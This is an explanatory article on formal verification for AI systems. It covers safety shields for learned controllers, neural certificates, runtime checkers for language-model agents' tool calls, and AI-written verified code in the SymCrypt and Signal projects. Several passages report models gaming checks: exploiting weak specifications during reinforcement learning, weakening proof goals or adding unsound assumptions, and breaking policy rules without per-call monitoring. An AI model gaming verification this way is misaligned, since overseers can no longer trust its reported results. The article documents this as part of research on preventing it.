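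Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the network commands full acceleration. Accelerating for one period and then braking to a stop would take 27.5125 m. At d = 27 m, the shield overrides the command and brakes fully. One period later the car is moving at 19.2 m/s with 25.04 m to go and needs 23.04 m to stop, which leaves a margin of 2 m. At d = 28 m, the shield allows the command. The car then reaches 20.2 m/s with 25.99 m to go and needs 25.5025 m to stop. If the network commands full acceleration again, the car would need 28.04 m, which is more than it has, so the shield brakes.

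The proof is by induction over the readings. The car starts in a state that satisfies d ≥ v²/(2b). Suppose this invariant holds at some reading. If the network's command passes the test, the car will still have room to stop at the end of the period, because the test checks this. If the command fails, the shield brakes fully, which leaves the margin unchanged. Either way the invariant holds at the next reading, and therefore at all of them. The argument doesn't depend on how the network chose c, so the car would stop before the line even if the commands came from a random number generator. If faulty arithmetic produces an error value instead of a number, comparisons with it are false, so the shield brakes.

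Full braking is often harsher than necessary. At 20 m/s with 27 m available, holding speed needs exactly 27 m, so the shield could replace the commanded acceleration with a steady speed. A shield that always picks the largest safe acceleration below the network's command would be more comfortable, and the same proof covers it. The builder should add a few centimetres to "needed" to allow for the computer's rounding.

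KeYmaera X can check proofs of this kind. According to Creighton, the correctness of results from its predecessor depended on 66,000 lines of code. KeYmaera X is about as large overall, but the correctness of its results depends on only 2,000 lines. The proof also depends on physical assumptions. It no longer applies on a wet road where the brakes provide less than 8 m/s² of deceleration.

### Synthesising a shield

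An engineer worked out the formula for the braking shield by hand, but a synthesizer can construct a shield automatically from a specification and a model of the environment. The specification is often written in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events over time. To enforce the specification "the robot never turns left three times in a row", for example, the shield has to remember the last two turns. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that synthesis divides the variables into those that the environment sets and those that the system sets, and searches for a system that meets the specification whatever the environment does.

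A simplified car shows how this works. The road consists of cells, and the car's speed is the number of cells it moves per step. Before each move, the car can lower its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one. The synthesizer marks every state beyond the line as lost. It then also marks as lost every state from which all commands lead to a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more such states.

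At speed 3 with one cell left, the car moves two cells even if it brakes, so the first round marks that state. The same round also marks speed 2 with no cells left. The next round marks speed 3 with two cells left, because braking from there leads to speed 2 with no cells left. At speed 3 with three cells left, the car can move two cells, then one, and stop at the line, so that state stays unmarked. The states that remain unmarked form the invariant, and the shield allows any command that leads to one of them.

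Sometimes no safe state remains. Suppose the obstacle may move one cell towards the car in any step. A car that has stopped at the line can't avoid a collision, because it can't reverse. The same is true of a car that has stopped one cell away, and so on along the whole road, so no shield exists for this specification and model. The builder has to change the problem by letting the car reverse, assuming that the obstacle stops, or requiring only that the car is stationary when they touch.

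Poor sensors can have the same effect. If the distance reading may be wrong by up to one metre, the braking shield has to subtract a metre from every reading. If the error has no limit, only a car that never moves is safe. Even when a shield exists, it protects only cars that start in an unmarked state.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) synthesised shields from temporal logic and used them during training. In most of its experiments, the shield also improved learning. According to the paper, the method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. The paper argues that this is unavoidable when the allowed actions depend on the state, because without such a model the shield cannot determine which actions to block.

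The model must also be small enough to search. Ten variables with a hundred values each give 10^20 states, so builders use simplified models. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces Tempestry, a Python tool that synthesises shields for models with random events. It uses probabilistic model checkers, which calculate how likely an event is from each state. The paper lists extensions to environments the agent can only partly observe and to systems that mix software with continuous motion. Another extension uses a neural network verifier to find the regions where the network could be unsafe, and activates the shield only there.

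### Learned certificates

For a drone whose rotors tilt and lift it at the same time, nobody has a simple formula for the states from which it can recover. A second network can supply a candidate by assigning a number to each state, and a verifier checks that these numbers have the properties the proof needs.

A barrier function h separates states that are safe to enter from the rest. It must be negative at every unsafe state, and wherever it is not negative, some available command must satisfy

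```
rate of change of h ≥ −α·h
```

for a fixed positive number α. For the braking controller, h = d − v²/(2b) is a barrier function, and its value is the margin. If the car's acceleration is c, h changes at the rate −v − v·c/b. Full braking makes this zero, so a suitable command always exists. The number α limits how quickly the car may use up its margin. At 20 m/s with a margin of 5 m, α = 1 requires braking at 6 m/s² or harder, while α = 10 permits full acceleration.

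A Lyapunov function V, unlike a barrier function, proves that a system reaches its target. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step. If κ is 0.1, V falls below a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps.

The condition has to hold throughout a region such as "all states with V below ρ", which usually has a curved edge, while verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give a version that a verifier can check over a surrounding box:

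```
for every state x in the box:
  V(x) ≥ ρ, or
  V(next(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and next(x) is in the box
```

States outside the curved region pass the check automatically. From a state inside it, the system moves to a state with a smaller V, so it stays inside. The function next(x) combines the controller network with the physics, and the verifier uses branch and bound to bound the whole expression.

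Builders usually train the controller and the certificate together. They can search for states that break the condition and add them to the training data, or train directly on the bounds the verifier calculates. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, the tutorial reports that training on the bounds made the networks five times faster to verify.

The time a proof takes rises steeply with the number of state variables. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained controllers with Lyapunov functions for systems of increasing size:

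| System | State variables | What they established | Size of region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque limit | 2 | Proof that it reaches a small set around the target | 2,947 | 3.6 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path, larger control limit | 2 | The same | 122 | 3.8 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a moving cart | 4 | The same | 306 | 21 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof only that it never leaves a certain region | Not given for that region | 58 hours |
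| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof; more than a million simulated flights reached the target | About 10^9, by simulation | – |

The region sizes are average volumes in units that mix positions, angles and speeds, so they can't be compared between systems. For the cart, the region was more than 330 times as large as the best earlier one. For the drone with six variables, the verifier checked only a very thin band at the region's edge. This shows that the drone can't leave the region, but not that it ever settles. For the drone with twelve variables, searches often still found states that broke the Lyapunov condition, and the simulated flights don't prove that the drone is stable.

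The number of boxes to check can multiply with each added variable, but better tools have made checking much faster. On the two-variable systems, the older solver dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours, while α,β-CROWN took under four seconds. On the cart, dReal returned no answer.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) report a similar improvement for barrier functions. They divided the region of states into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and split any piece whose bounds were too loose. On an ordinary desktop computer with an old graphics card, they verified all six of their barrier functions over the whole region. Five took between 1.7 and 145 seconds each, and the sixth took 36 minutes and needed about three million pieces. dReal verified two of the same networks,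 in 11 and 30 minutes, and ran out of time on two others.

General solvers still work when the networks are small. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal to certify a controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet, a system with three state variables. *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) used the SMT solver Z3 to check a 153-parameter neural barrier function for a flexible robot arm in 5.35 seconds.

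Even the drone examples use tiny networks. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025), the controller for the six-variable drone has two layers of width eight. The region to be verified extends only 0.75 units from the target in each direction, although it includes tilts of up to 90 degrees.

Some designs reduce what the verifier has to check. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose structure guarantees that the Lyapunov function V is positive away from the target. The paper leaves systems with more variables to future work. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole sets of states, and once training converges, the barrier function is valid without a separate check. The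 guarantee then depends on the training code, which is harder to audit than a small checker.

These proofs can use a network to model the physics. The competition organised by Ladner and colleagues includes a drone example in which a small ReLU network approximates the equations of motion. A proof for this example applies to the approximation, so a builder would also need a bound on how far the network differs from the real equations.

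A shield can use a barrier function that allows a choice of commands. Vertovec and colleagues verified that at each state some command satisfies the barrier condition, so a shield can look for the one nearest to the network's command. A Lyapunov function for a particular controller is less flexible, because the builder must verify it again whenever the controller changes.

### The embedding gap

A proof about the car uses metres and seconds, but a network usually receives inputs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The verifier therefore proves something about the rescaled numbers, while the rest of the proof needs a statement about metres. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two. They study neuro-symbolic programs, which combine learned components with ordinary code. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has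 two programmes on assured combinations of learning and reasoning, ANSR and CLARA.

The example is a car on a straight road 6 m wide in a crosswind. In each unit of time, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the sensor that measures the car's distance from the centre is wrong by at most 0.25 m. A network reads the current sensor value s and the previous value p and outputs a change y in the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

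If the car kept drifting at the same rate, its next position would be about 2s − p. The network has to cancel most of that:

```
if s and p are both between −3.25 and 3.25,
then −1.25 < y + 2s − p < 1.25
```

Sensor errors can shift the predicted position by 0.75 m, because the current reading counts twice, and the wind can add another metre. Together with the limit of 1.25 m, that makes 3 m, which is half the width of the road. Daggitt and colleagues used the proof assistant Agda to prove, by induction over time, that any controller that satisfies this limit keeps the car on the road.

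The network doesn't receive s and p in metres. Other code first converts them with the formula (s + 4)/8, so 3.25 m becomes 0.90625 and −3.25 m becomes 0.09375. If x0 and x1 are the converted readings, then 2s − p equals 16·x0 − 8·x1 − 4. One of the two questions for the verifier Marabou is whether any inputs satisfy

```
0.09375 ≤ x0 ≤ 0.90625
0.09375 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.90625
16·x0 − 8·x1 + y ≤ 2.75
```

where y is the network's output for x0 and x1. Such inputs would break the lower limit of −1.25. The other question covers the upper limit. If Marabou finds no solution to either, the network has the required property.

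Those inequalities are hard to recognise as statements about a road. Without a tool like Vehicle, an engineer writes the property separately for training, for the verifier and for the proof assistant, and judges by eye whether the three versions agree. If one engineer assumes readings from −4 to 4 m and another writes conversion code for −5 to 5 m, Marabou and Agda can both accept their parts even though the inputs in the running car represent different readings from the ones the first engineer assumed.

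In Vehicle, the engineer writes the property once, in metres, along with the conversion to the network's units. The compiler generates a penalty for training, queries for Marabou and a statement in Agda. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres. The network is too large for Agda to check, so Agda takes the result from Vehicle, which stores a fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has run on the new network.

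The Agda proof depends on Marabou's results being correct, and researchers have found bugs in Marabou. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations for training and for Marabou are sound, but they have not proved this for the translation into Agda. Vehicle also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, and it can verify only linear conditions that don't combine "for all" and "there exists" in certain ways. Daggitt and colleagues describe their car example as a toy scenario and say the method doesn't easily apply to images or language.

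The braking shield avoids much of this difficulty. It checks the command after conversion to m/s² and reads d and v directly, so nobody needs to prove anything about the numbers inside the network.

### Checking an agent's actions

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a function that cancels an airline booking. Code can check each call before it runs, just as a shield checks commands to the brakes. *ActGov* (2026) checks a short record of each call against a set of policies and runs the tool only if this deterministic check allows it. *MENTOR* (2026) translates a written procedure into temporal logic for the order of the calls and SMT constraints for their arguments.

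*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also checks the agent's plan before the agent calls any tool. An airline's policy might forbid cancelling a booking after any of its flights has flown. The rule becomes a formula requiring every call that cancels a booking to follow a call that checked the same booking and found no flown flights. The language model writes its plan in a small programming language, and the program verifier Dafny checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules, that every call has valid arguments and that the plan can't get stuck. If a plan cancels bookings made within 24 hours but skips the check for flown flights, Dafny rejects it and the model tries again.

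A model may not follow its plan, even when the plan is correct. When He and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 50 airline tasks with verified plans but no check on individual calls, it broke rules 12 times. Soteria therefore also checks each call against the rules. If it blocks one, the model can use the plan to find another way to finish the task.

A monitor that only blocks calls can't enforce a rule that requires the agent to do something later. One rule in the tests, for example, requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria checks that every path through the plan includes the later step, and when the task ends it looks for required steps that the agent hasn't done.

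Over 207 tasks and four models, Soteria recorded no violations. This is what its design should produce, because the monitor blocks any call that would break the formulas used to count violations. The number of tasks completed tells more about the cost of safety. For Claude Opus 4.6, the percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Tasks | Completed without a guardrail | Completed without a guardrail or a violation | Same, with the best existing guardrail | Same, with Soteria |
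|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 32 | 26 | 28 | 44 |
| Retail (114) | 61 | 53 | 44 | 103 |
| Files, documents and terminal (43) | 13 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

On the retail tasks, the agent got fewer correct results with each of the three existing guardrails than without one. The worst guardrail reduced correct results from 53 to 34. An agent that is refused halfway through a task may have no way to finish it. Each task ran only once, however, so some of the difference may be chance. On the last group of tasks, Soteria completed five fewer than the unguarded agent, but that agent broke a rule in eight of the 13 it completed.

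The large gains on airline and retail tasks probably come from the plans. Verification alone doesn't explain them, because Soteria also had a library of checked procedures for common requests. Soteria also costs more, at about $0.80 per airline task with Opus 4.6, compared with $0.32 without a guardrail.

The least certain step is turning the policy into formulas. A language model drafted the formulas, and people then compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each group of tasks and produced sets of 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When He and colleagues audited the results, they still found some rules encoded wrongly and others missing. By Dijkstra's formula p^N, even if each of 24 rules had a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole set would have only about a 79 percent chance of being right.

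*MANTRA* (2026) searches for such mistakes automatically. It takes two formal descriptions of the same procedure, one of how the tools behave and one of what counts as compliance, and uses Z3 to look for a sequence of calls on which they conflict. This works like the independent formalisations of the braking specification and has the same limitation.

Some systems also translate information into formal terms while the agent is running. MENTOR uses a language model to turn the task and some tool outputs into formal events. Amazon Web Services offers automated-reasoning checks for chatbots. A language model translates a company's policy into logic, and later does the same for each answer so that a solver can compare the two. People can review the policy's formulas in advance, but nobody reviews the translation of each answer. If the model translates "up to 30 days" as "at least 30 days", the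 solver will check the wrong claim, even though its reasoning is correct.

Even a perfect set of rules covers only what it mentions. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel Friday's flight, but the agent picks Monday's booking. It looks up that booking, confirms that none of its flights has departed and that the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. The agent has followed every rule but cancelled the wrong flight, because no rule requires the booking to match the customer's request.

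## Having a language model write the code and its proof

Shields, action checkers and the programs that replace networks are all ordinary code. Until recently, proving such code correct could take specialists months or years. Language models can now write both the code and the proof, a task researchers call verified code generation or vericoding. A person supplies or approves the specification. The model writes a program and a proof, a checker returns any errors, and the model revises its work until the checker accepts it.

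### The write-check-revise loop

Suppose the task is to find the position of the largest score in a non-empty list. Image classifiers usually end with this step, because the network gives every label a score and the surrounding code picks the label with the highest one. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a complete answer looks like this:

```
method Best(s: seq<int>) returns (k: nat)
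  requires |s| > 0
  ensures k < |s|
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < |s| ==> s[j] <= s[k]
{
  k := 0;
  var i := 1;
  while i < |s|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |s|
    invariant k < i
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> s[j] <= s[k]
  {
    if s[i] > s[k] { k := i; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Here |s| is the length of the list, and positions start at zero. The "requires" line states what the program may assume. The two "ensures" lines form the postcondition: k is a position in the list, and no score is greater than the one at k. The model writes everything below them. The variable i counts the scores examined so far, and k is the position of the largest one.

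If a model leaves out the last invariant, Dafny reports that "a postcondition could not be proved on this return path" and points to the second "ensures" line, although the program is correct. Dafny checks every combination of values that the invariants allow when the loop ends, rather than running the loop. For the scores 3 and 9, the values i = 2 and k = 0 satisfy the other two invariants, but the score at position 0 is not the largest. The program never reaches that state, but only the missing invariant excludes it.

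Given the error, the model adds the missing line. Dafny must then prove that the invariant holds before the loop, when the program has examined only position 0, and that each pass preserves it. If s[i] is greater than s[k], then k moves to i, and s[i] also exceeds every earlier score. Otherwise, s[i] is no greater than s[k], and k stays where it is. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the list, so the invariant covers every score and implies the postcondition. The SMT solver proves each step, and Dafny accepts the program.

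If the model had written j <= i in the invariant instead of j < i, the invariant would have included a score that the loop had not yet examined. For the scores 3 and 9, it would have required 9 to be at most 3 before the first pass. Dafny would have rejected the invariant, indicating that the model should repair that line rather than the program.

For the scores 4, 9, 7 and 9, the postcondition still allows either position 1 or position 3. This program returns 1, but a later revision could return 3 and still satisfy the postcondition. If other code relies on the earliest position, the specification needs another line requiring it.

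A proof assistant gives the model more detailed feedback, because it displays exactly what remains to be proved. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proves facts about C programs in Rocq. In its example, the invariant guarantees that every array element before position i fits into 32 bits. The agent had to prove the same for an element at position m, where m ≤ i. It first applied the invariant directly, and Rocq showed that m < i remained to be proved. The agent then split the proof into the cases m < i and m = i. Applying the invariant worked for m < i. For m = i, the fact it needed was already among the assumptions under a defined name, so the agent looked up the definition and finished the proof.

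An earlier system, AutoRocq, found the same two cases but never expanded the definition and ran out of budget. On 280 such lemmas, ProofCoder proved 60 percent and AutoRocq 47 percent, at about twice the cost. Nobody has established which of the remaining lemmas have proofs, so some may be false. ProofCoder's environment prevents the agent from changing the theorem or using commands that skip a proof.

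### SMT-backed verifiers and proof assistants

Dafny and Verus, a similar verifier for Rust, leave most of the reasoning to an SMT solver. For the largest-score program, the model had to write three invariants but no proof steps. In Lean, it would also have to guide the proof with commands called tactics, which range from single steps to automatic searches.

The solver's help is convenient but hard to predict. It searches using rules of thumb, so a harmless change, such as adding an unrelated fact, can turn a proof that took a second into one that never finishes. When the solver fails, the model may be unable to determine whether the claim is false, the invariant is too weak or the proof only needs a hint. Lean proofs are longer, but they can use mathematics that an SMT solver can't handle, and when a step fails, Lean shows the goal that remains to be proved.

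The two kinds of tool also require trust in different things. A Dafny result depends on the software that translates the program into formulas and on the solver, both of which are large. A Lean proof depends mainly on the small kernel, although a proof about a Rust or C program also depends on the translation into Lean.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its verifier, Velvet, works inside Lean. It turns an annotated program into conditions to be proved, and a Lean theorem guarantees that proving them is enough to verify the program. One example program decides whether a number is not prime by trying divisors up to its square root. For this program, Velvet produces 15 conditions, and automatic tools prove 14 of them. The last is the fact from number theory that a number above 1 is prime exactly when no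 integer from 2 up to its square root divides it. A person or an AI prover can prove it in Lean. With the same budget, a system built on Velvet produced significantly more fully verified programs than one that used Lean alone.

### Planning the code and the proof together

Two programs that give the same results can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. *P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the largest value in a non-empty list. One program is recursive and takes the greater of the first element and the largest value in the rest of the list. The proof follows the same pattern, assuming that the result is right for the rest of the list and then checking one more element.

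The other program goes through the list and keeps the largest value so far. It is shorter, but the specification is too weak to prove by induction because it doesn't mention the value the program carries along. The model first has to prove that, for any starting value, the program returns the largest of that value and all the elements. This more general statement plays the same role as the missing invariant in the Dafny program. A model that writes the code first may go through many failed proof attempts before discovering that it needs the more general statement.

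P3 therefore has the model outline the program and its proof together before writing either. Each plan names the helper lemmas, and the system chooses the plan that seems to need the least proof work. The plan must also use any required algorithm. Otherwise, the easiest plan for searching a sorted list would be to check every element, which is simpler to prove correct than binary search but much slower.

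Li, Yang and colleagues tested P3 with four models on three benchmarks. P3 solved between 4.6 and 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two ordinary approaches. Part of that gain might have come from planning itself, so they also tried planning the program alone. Planning the program and its proof together was still 3.3 to 8.3 points better.

*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, IDS, that builds a program and its proof in small steps. IDS leaves unfinished parts as placeholders, and Rocq checks everything else. For a simple counter, the specification requires that a new counter reads zero and that each increase adds one to the reading. An agent can decide how to store the count, prove that a new counter reads zero and postpone the rest. Rocq then confirms that the finished parts fit together, but it can't check whether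 the postponed statements are true. If the number of placeholders stops falling, IDS returns to an earlier design or starts a new one.

Agarwal and colleagues used IDS to build databases that keep copies of their data on several machines. One specification requires that a client always sees its own earlier writes, no matter how messages between the machines are delayed or reordered. IDS produced a verified program for all seven specifications, taking an average of 6.8 hours and $106 per program. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code each succeeded on two with the same instructions and budget. Experts had needed 9 to 12 months for a comparable proof. Six of the seven specifications came from the project itself, so it would be useful to test the system on specifications written by others.

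Failed proofs can also reveal mistakes in the code. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents that fail to prove something have to explain why. A coordinating agent then decides whether to try again, change the plan or revise the program. The system accepts an agent's claim that a statement is false only when Lean confirms a proof or a counterexample.

In one task, two models wrote push–relabel, a standard algorithm for finding how much can flow through a network of pipes. Their programs passed every test a judging agent had devised, but the proofs failed. An agent found that the program violated its specification on a network whose list of pipes included the same pipe twice. The system, using Claude Opus 5, then repaired the program and proved it correct.

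The specification in this task treated repeated pipes differently from the textbook definition. The system could change only the program, so it adapted a standard algorithm to fit the specification. If the specification had been wrong, the same process would have replaced a good program with a bad one and supplied a valid proof that the bad one met the specification.

### Training models with the checker as the reward

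Developers can also use a checker's results to train the model. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and the checker accepts or rejects each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the accepted ones, without anyone having to write a correct proof by hand. AlphaProof, which in 2024 performed at silver-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, learned this way, with Lean as the checker.

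Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, applied the idea to open-weight models that write Dafny programs, using GRPO, a training method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. If one attempt in eight passes, the average reward is 1/8, so the successful attempt scores 7/8 above the average and each of the others 1/8 below it. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the comparison. This makes the start of training difficult. If all tasks were equally hard, a pass rate of 2.2 percent would leave about 84 percent of groups of eight without a success.

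In Tan's first experiment, the pass rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but the models had partly learned to exploit weak specifications. If the largest-score task required only that k be a position in the list, for example, a program that always returns 0 would earn the full reward, and training would encourage the model to write more programs like it. Tan removed tasks with such gaps and let the model see Dafny's errors and try again within an episode. On the cleaned tasks, training produced a smaller but more credible improvement, from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

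Training therefore needs better specifications than a one-off proof does. If a specification has a gap, a model that makes thousands of attempts will probably find it and learn to exploit it, while a person who asks for one program may never receive a solution that does so.

### How success rates changed

*A benchmark for vericoding*, published by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues in September 2025, contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Models generally available at the time solved 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. The tasks differ between languages, so the rates allow only a rough comparison, but they fit the difference in how much of the proof each tool completes automatically.

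Lean has since largely caught up on short programs. Verina has 189 tasks, and AlgoVeri has 77 that involve harder algorithms. In the results below, the specification is given and the system writes the program and the proof:

| System | Published | Verina (189 tasks) | AlgoVeri (77 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier results that Agarwal and colleagues cite | Before May 2026 | 38 | 31 |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | March 2026 | 130 | 48 |
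| IDS with GPT-5.4 | May 2026 | 176 | 65 |
| Claude Code or Codex with one of four newer models | October 2026 | 189 | 69 to 71 |
| MAESTRO with the same four models | October 2026 | 189 | 75 to 76 |

The systems had different budgets, and IDS worked on AlgoVeri in Dafny rather than Lean. The last two rows come from Li, Shui and colleagues, who compared the four models under the same conditions. They developed MAESTRO, but most of them work for Amazon, which developed none of the four models. Each model solved every Verina task as an ordinary coding agent, without a special proof system.

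Verina has thus become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between the best systems. Its tasks have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. A perfect score doesn't mean that all 189 programs are useful, because Feng and colleagues found faults in about 10 percent of the reference specifications in Verina and CLEVER. Some were too weak and others expressed the wrong property.

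Companies that sell AI provers report similar results. Logical Intelligence's product page, *Aleph prover*, reports a perfect score on Verina for Aleph and 96.8 percent for Harmonic's Aristotle. On a set of 100 proof tasks from real software, the company claims 94 percent for Aleph, 69 percent for Aristotle and 65 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Aleph's Verina score is plausible because ordinary coding agents now achieve the same, but the comparison on real software is the company's own.

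There is also independent evidence on proofs from real software. Li, Shui and colleagues used a benchmark of 600 conditions from existing verification projects. The four ordinary coding agents proved between 574 and 589 of them. With Claude Opus 5, MAESTRO proved 589 and showed that the other 11 were false.

These conditions are small pieces of larger proofs that people had already divided up. Whole libraries are harder because their functions depend on one another. Li, Yang and colleagues created a benchmark from 108 open-source libraries. Some of its specifications connect several functions. For example, if a program stores a setting, a later lookup must return it unless a higher-priority setting exists. Tan built another benchmark from a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography, and his agents' early results on it were weak. Two large projects from late 2026 show more clearly what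 agents can do when experts prepare the work.

### Microsoft's cryptographic library

Windows and Microsoft's Azure cloud use the cryptographic library SymCrypt. Microsoft is gradually rewriting it in Rust and, according to its *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, announced in June 2025 that it would verify the new algorithms. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

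They did not rewrite the code to make it easier to verify. A tool called Charon takes the compiler's intermediate version of the Rust program, and another, Aeneas, translates it into Lean functions. Aeneas can leave memory addresses out of the translation because Rust restricts which part of a program may change a piece of memory. People and agents separately write the official cryptographic standard in Lean, as nearly line by line as possible, so that an expert can compare the two texts. Agents then prove that the translated program does what the standard requires for every permitted input and never stops with a runtime error.

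A small function from ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers, shows what such a proof involves. The function finds the remainder when x is divided by 3,329, but it avoids division, which is slow:

```
quotient = (x * 1290168) >> 32
x = x - quotient * 3329
```

The operation >> 32 divides by 2^32 and drops the fraction. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671, which is correct. The theorem assumes that x is less than 6,658. Lean has to check that the multiplications fit in 64 bits, that the subtraction never goes below zero and that the result is always the remainder. The project's tactics prove all three automatically.

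The whole project covers 16,680 lines of Rust. Agents produced about 5,100 theorems with nearly 125,000 lines of proof:

| Component | Status | Rust, lines | Standard in Lean, lines | Proofs, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 hash functions | In use | 1,741 | 140 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM key exchange | In use | 2,349 | 308 | 25,389 |
| AES encryption | Moving to Rust | 3,194 | 205 | 21,815 |
| ML-DSA signatures | Experimental | 3,352 | 500 | 35,006 |
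| Everything else | Experimental, or used only for verification | 6,044 | 1,674 | 31,744 |
| Total | | 16,680 | 2,827 | 124,777 |

SHA-3 and ML-KEM, the two components already in use, account for about a quarter of the Rust code. Much of the rest is new code that agents helped write, and the researchers don't claim it is ready for use in products.

The standards column shows where human review is most needed. An expert has to review 2,827 lines of standards and trusted hardware descriptions, and the main theorem statements, but not the proofs. This review matters because the models sometimes tried to succeed by weakening a goal or adding an unsound assumption.

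The work uncovered several bugs. One was in a function that compares two lists of 16-bit numbers in FrodoKEM, another key-exchange method. The function combines all the differences between the lists into one number, diff, which is zero only if they are equal. It then computes:

```
(diff - 1) >> 8
```

and keeps the last eight bits. If the lists are equal, subtracting 1 from zero wraps around to the largest 32-bit number, and the result is 255, which means "equal". Any other result should be 0. That works for a diff of 1, but for a diff of 257 the result is 1. Shifting by 16 bits instead of 8 fixes the function. The mistake was dangerous because the program could return a value that depended on a secret even after a security check had failed.

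Another bug was in the SHA-3 code that SymCrypt already used. If a program requested output in several parts, some of the bytes could be wrong. The agent could not complete the proof for this case, so it wrote a bug report and suggested a one-line correction. The SymCrypt team found the same bug independently by comparing the code's output with that of another implementation, so testing was enough to catch it.

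Ho and colleagues estimate that verifying the code from scratch costs a few dollars per line of Rust on average, though the cost varies widely between algorithms and models. At three dollars a line, the whole project would cost about $50,000, or 40 cents per line of proof. That estimate covers the agents' work, not the years researchers spent on the tools or the time experts spent on reviews.

Early in the project, one part of ML-KEM took about six months to verify. By September 2026, an agent could write the standard in Lean, program a whole new algorithm and verify it in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. Both the tools and the models had improved in the meantime, so the speedup did not come only from the models. But the choice of model made a clear difference on seven difficult proofs. Claude Opus 5 was the only one of three models to finish all seven in single sessions,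 and it was about 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and cost 2.5 times less.

The proofs assume that the Rust compiler, Charon and Aeneas work correctly. They don't cover side channels, in which an attacker learns a secret from something like the time a calculation takes. Microsoft checks for those with other methods.

In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) also translate production Rust code into Lean and use the commercial systems Aristotle and Aleph to complete the proofs.

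### Signal's compiled code

Researchers compiled libsignal for AArch64, a 64-bit type of Arm processor, and used AlphaProof Code, the Google DeepMind system behind the Signal proofs, to prove properties of the machine code that the processor runs. If the compiler had introduced a mistake, the proof would have failed, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But the proof needs an exact description of the processor's instructions, its memory and the behaviour of Linux. If one instruction is described wrongly, the proof doesn't apply to the real processor. Agents wrote the first version of these definitions, which are part of the 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

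Tom's Hardware reports that about 1.2 million lines of Lean concern the reasoning behind the protocol, while 5.3 million connect the machine instructions to it. About four fifths of the lines were therefore needed to extend the proof to the compiled program.

According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the theorems cover PQXDH, which sets up a shared secret between two people, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during their conversation. The theorems show that messages stay confidential, that the participants are who they claim to be, and that certain protections hold even if an attacker obtains some of the keys. For example, an attacker who steals today's keys should not be able to read yesterday's messages.

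The project did not verify the whole Signal app or every kind of phone. It also assumes that the basic cryptographic operations meet their specifications. SymCrypt's proofs cover operations of this kind, but in different code, so they don't directly justify this assumption. The project also doesn't protect against an attacker who stays on the phone and keeps reading its secrets.

Human experts reviewed every specification. People also defined the scope of the work and prepared instructions for the Gemini-based agents. The agents marked one percent of the codebase for human review, which would be about 65,000 lines if the figure refers to all the Lean text. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that the verification took four weeks and that such work has historically taken expert teams years. UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the agents found no new vulnerabilities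 and that Google has not disclosed the cost.

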